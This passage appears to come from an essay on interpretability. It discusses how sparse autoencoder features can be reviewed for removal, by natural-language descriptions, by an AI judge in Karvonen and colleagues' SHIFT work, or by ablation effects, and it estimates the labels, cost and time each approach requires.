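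An NLA also seems unlikely to reveal a concept that has no words. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction, so the descriptions seem to convey information through their ordinary meaning. The NLA might describe an unfamiliar concept as the nearest familiar one, or the concept might be part of the 20–40% of the variance that the descriptions miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words.

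### An AI judge in place of a reviewer

Once features have descriptions or examples, another model can select which ones to ban. In 2024 work on autoencoders, Karvonen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a person to pick out irrelevant features in SHIFT. They gave Claude five texts that activated each feature and five tokens that the feature made more likely. Claude then scored from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to concepts such as "gender" and "nurse".

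The researchers labelled 60 examples themselves to compare with the judge's labels. Agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for professions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores show only moderate agreement and are probably too high, because the researchers had used disagreements with their own labels to improve the judge's instructions. The judge also tended to give a score of 0 to features that were related to a concept.

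Errors like these may not matter much for comparing autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues measured how well SHIFT worked with many autoencoders, with and without the judge's filter. The two sets of scores were correlated (r = 0.81), so autoencoders that did well without the judge usually did well with it.

The high correlation doesn't show that the judge was right about individual features, because it compares whole autoencoders. It would be high even if the judge's verdicts were random, as long as they removed similar shares of useful features from each autoencoder. If anything, it suggests that the filter changed little.

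It reveals even less about unfamiliar features, because the judge could only relate features to concepts on a list written by people and was told to treat any feature it couldn't describe as unrelated to all of them. What happens to such a feature then depends on the rule for banning features, not on evidence about the feature itself. Developers who ablate everything unrelated to the task will remove a useful feature that nobody understands, while those who ablate only what is related to a known shortcut will keep an unknown shortcut. Agreement between several AI judges wouldn't settle whether to ban the feature either, since they learned from similar human text and could all misunderstand it.

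### Judging a feature by what it does

Developers can also ablate the feature without describing it and see what changes. But they need a standard to judge whether the change is good or bad, and they usually use a set of labeled examples.

Karvonen and colleagues trained classifiers on the same kind of biased biographies that Marks and colleagues used. With Pythia-70M, the classifier relied mostly on gender, so they ablated gender features, and accuracy on professions rose from 72% to 91%. With the larger Gemma-2-2B, the classifier relied mostly on profession. To get a clear effect, they reversed the task and ablated profession features, which raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% and lowered accuracy on professions from 86% to 65%. The procedure was the same in both cases, and only the labels determined which feature counted as the shortcut.

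Checking a feature's effects can take many labels. Suppose that ablating a feature corrects 1.5% of a model's answers and spoils 0.5%, a net gain of one percentage point. It takes about 800 labelled cases for this gain to be two standard errors above zero. But about 2.3% of useless features, or 23,000 in a million, would pass that test by luck. Requiring five standard errors would reduce this to less than one in a million, but would take about 5,000 cases.

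Those cases would also have to come from data in which the shortcut fails. A developer who has 5,000 such cases could use them to retrain the model's last layer without looking at features. Judging features by their effects is therefore most useful when developers can tell good behaviour from bad without a labelled dataset, as they can in chess by using a strong engine.

Computer code is another such case. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues describe a function whose output Gemma-3-27B got wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed its two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. No one had to inspect an internal feature to find the cause, and running the function shows which answer is right. An AI agent found this and thousands of similar cases for about $1–2 each. However, the method tests changes to the prompt, so a person or an AI has to think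 of the right change first.

### How long would a review take?

At one minute per feature, a person would need about 16,700 hours, or eight working years, to review a dictionary of a million features. A sparse autoencoder usually covers only one layer of one model, and a new version of the model could require another review.

An AI judge would be much cheaper. Writing 500 tokens about each of the million features would cost $12,500 at the price Karvonen, Ong and colleagues quote for Claude Opus, $25 per million tokens. But even a 1% error rate would mean 10,000 wrong verdicts, and learning theory suggests that a single error by a teacher can cause many further mistakes.

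Reviewing only the features that matter for one task saves more time. Karvonen and colleagues ranked features by their influence on a classifier and ablated at most the top 50. A person could review 50 features in 50 minutes, which is 20,000 times faster than reviewing the whole dictionary. A thousand separate tasks would take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work.

Ranking features for the shorter list requires labelled examples of the task, and a feature that has little influence on those examples won't make the list, even if it matters a great deal elsewhere. Fifty is also not a natural limit. Karvonen and colleagues increased the number until they could see differences between autoencoders, and larger models needed more features.

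One minute per feature is also realistic only for features that people recognise. The chess grandmasters had to study several positions for each of AlphaZero's concepts. If five of the 50 features each took a day to learn, the review would take more than a working week instead of an hour.
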